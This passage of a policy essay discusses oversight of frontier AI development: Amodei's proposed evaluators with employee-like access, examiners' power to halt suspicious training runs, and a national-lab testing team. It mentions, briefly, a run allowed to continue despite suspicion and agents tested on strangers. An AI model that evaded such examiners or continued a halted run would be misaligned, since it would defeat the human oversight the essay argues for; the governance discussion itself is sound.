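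Anthropic's chief executive has proposed something similar. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, he added an outline for legislation that includes risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that the evaluators could work for the government or for licensed private organisations.

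An examiner at OpenAI on 27 June could have questioned the advice to let a suspicious run continue. But that would have achieved little unless the examiner could also stop the run, and the November framework doesn't clearly give examiners that power. It should let them stop a run at least until a senior official has reviewed the case.

Examiners who spend years inside one company may also start to see things as its staff do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, describes a way to reduce this danger. Resident examiners would follow a model's development, and a separate team from a national laboratory would test it before the company used it internally. This team would test models from every developer, so it could notice if one company's precautions were unusually weak.

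Finding these people will take time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that another plan for governing advanced AI relied on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop. This is a good reason not to promise a complete system in six months, but some checks need no new science. An examiner can already confirm that a test machine is offline, that someone is watching the run, and that the person on call has the authority to end it.

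Government examiners would also run dangerous tests, and UK AISI, a public body, exposed strangers to its agents. Government tests would need the same approval, the same quick warnings to victims and the same duty to pay as a company's.
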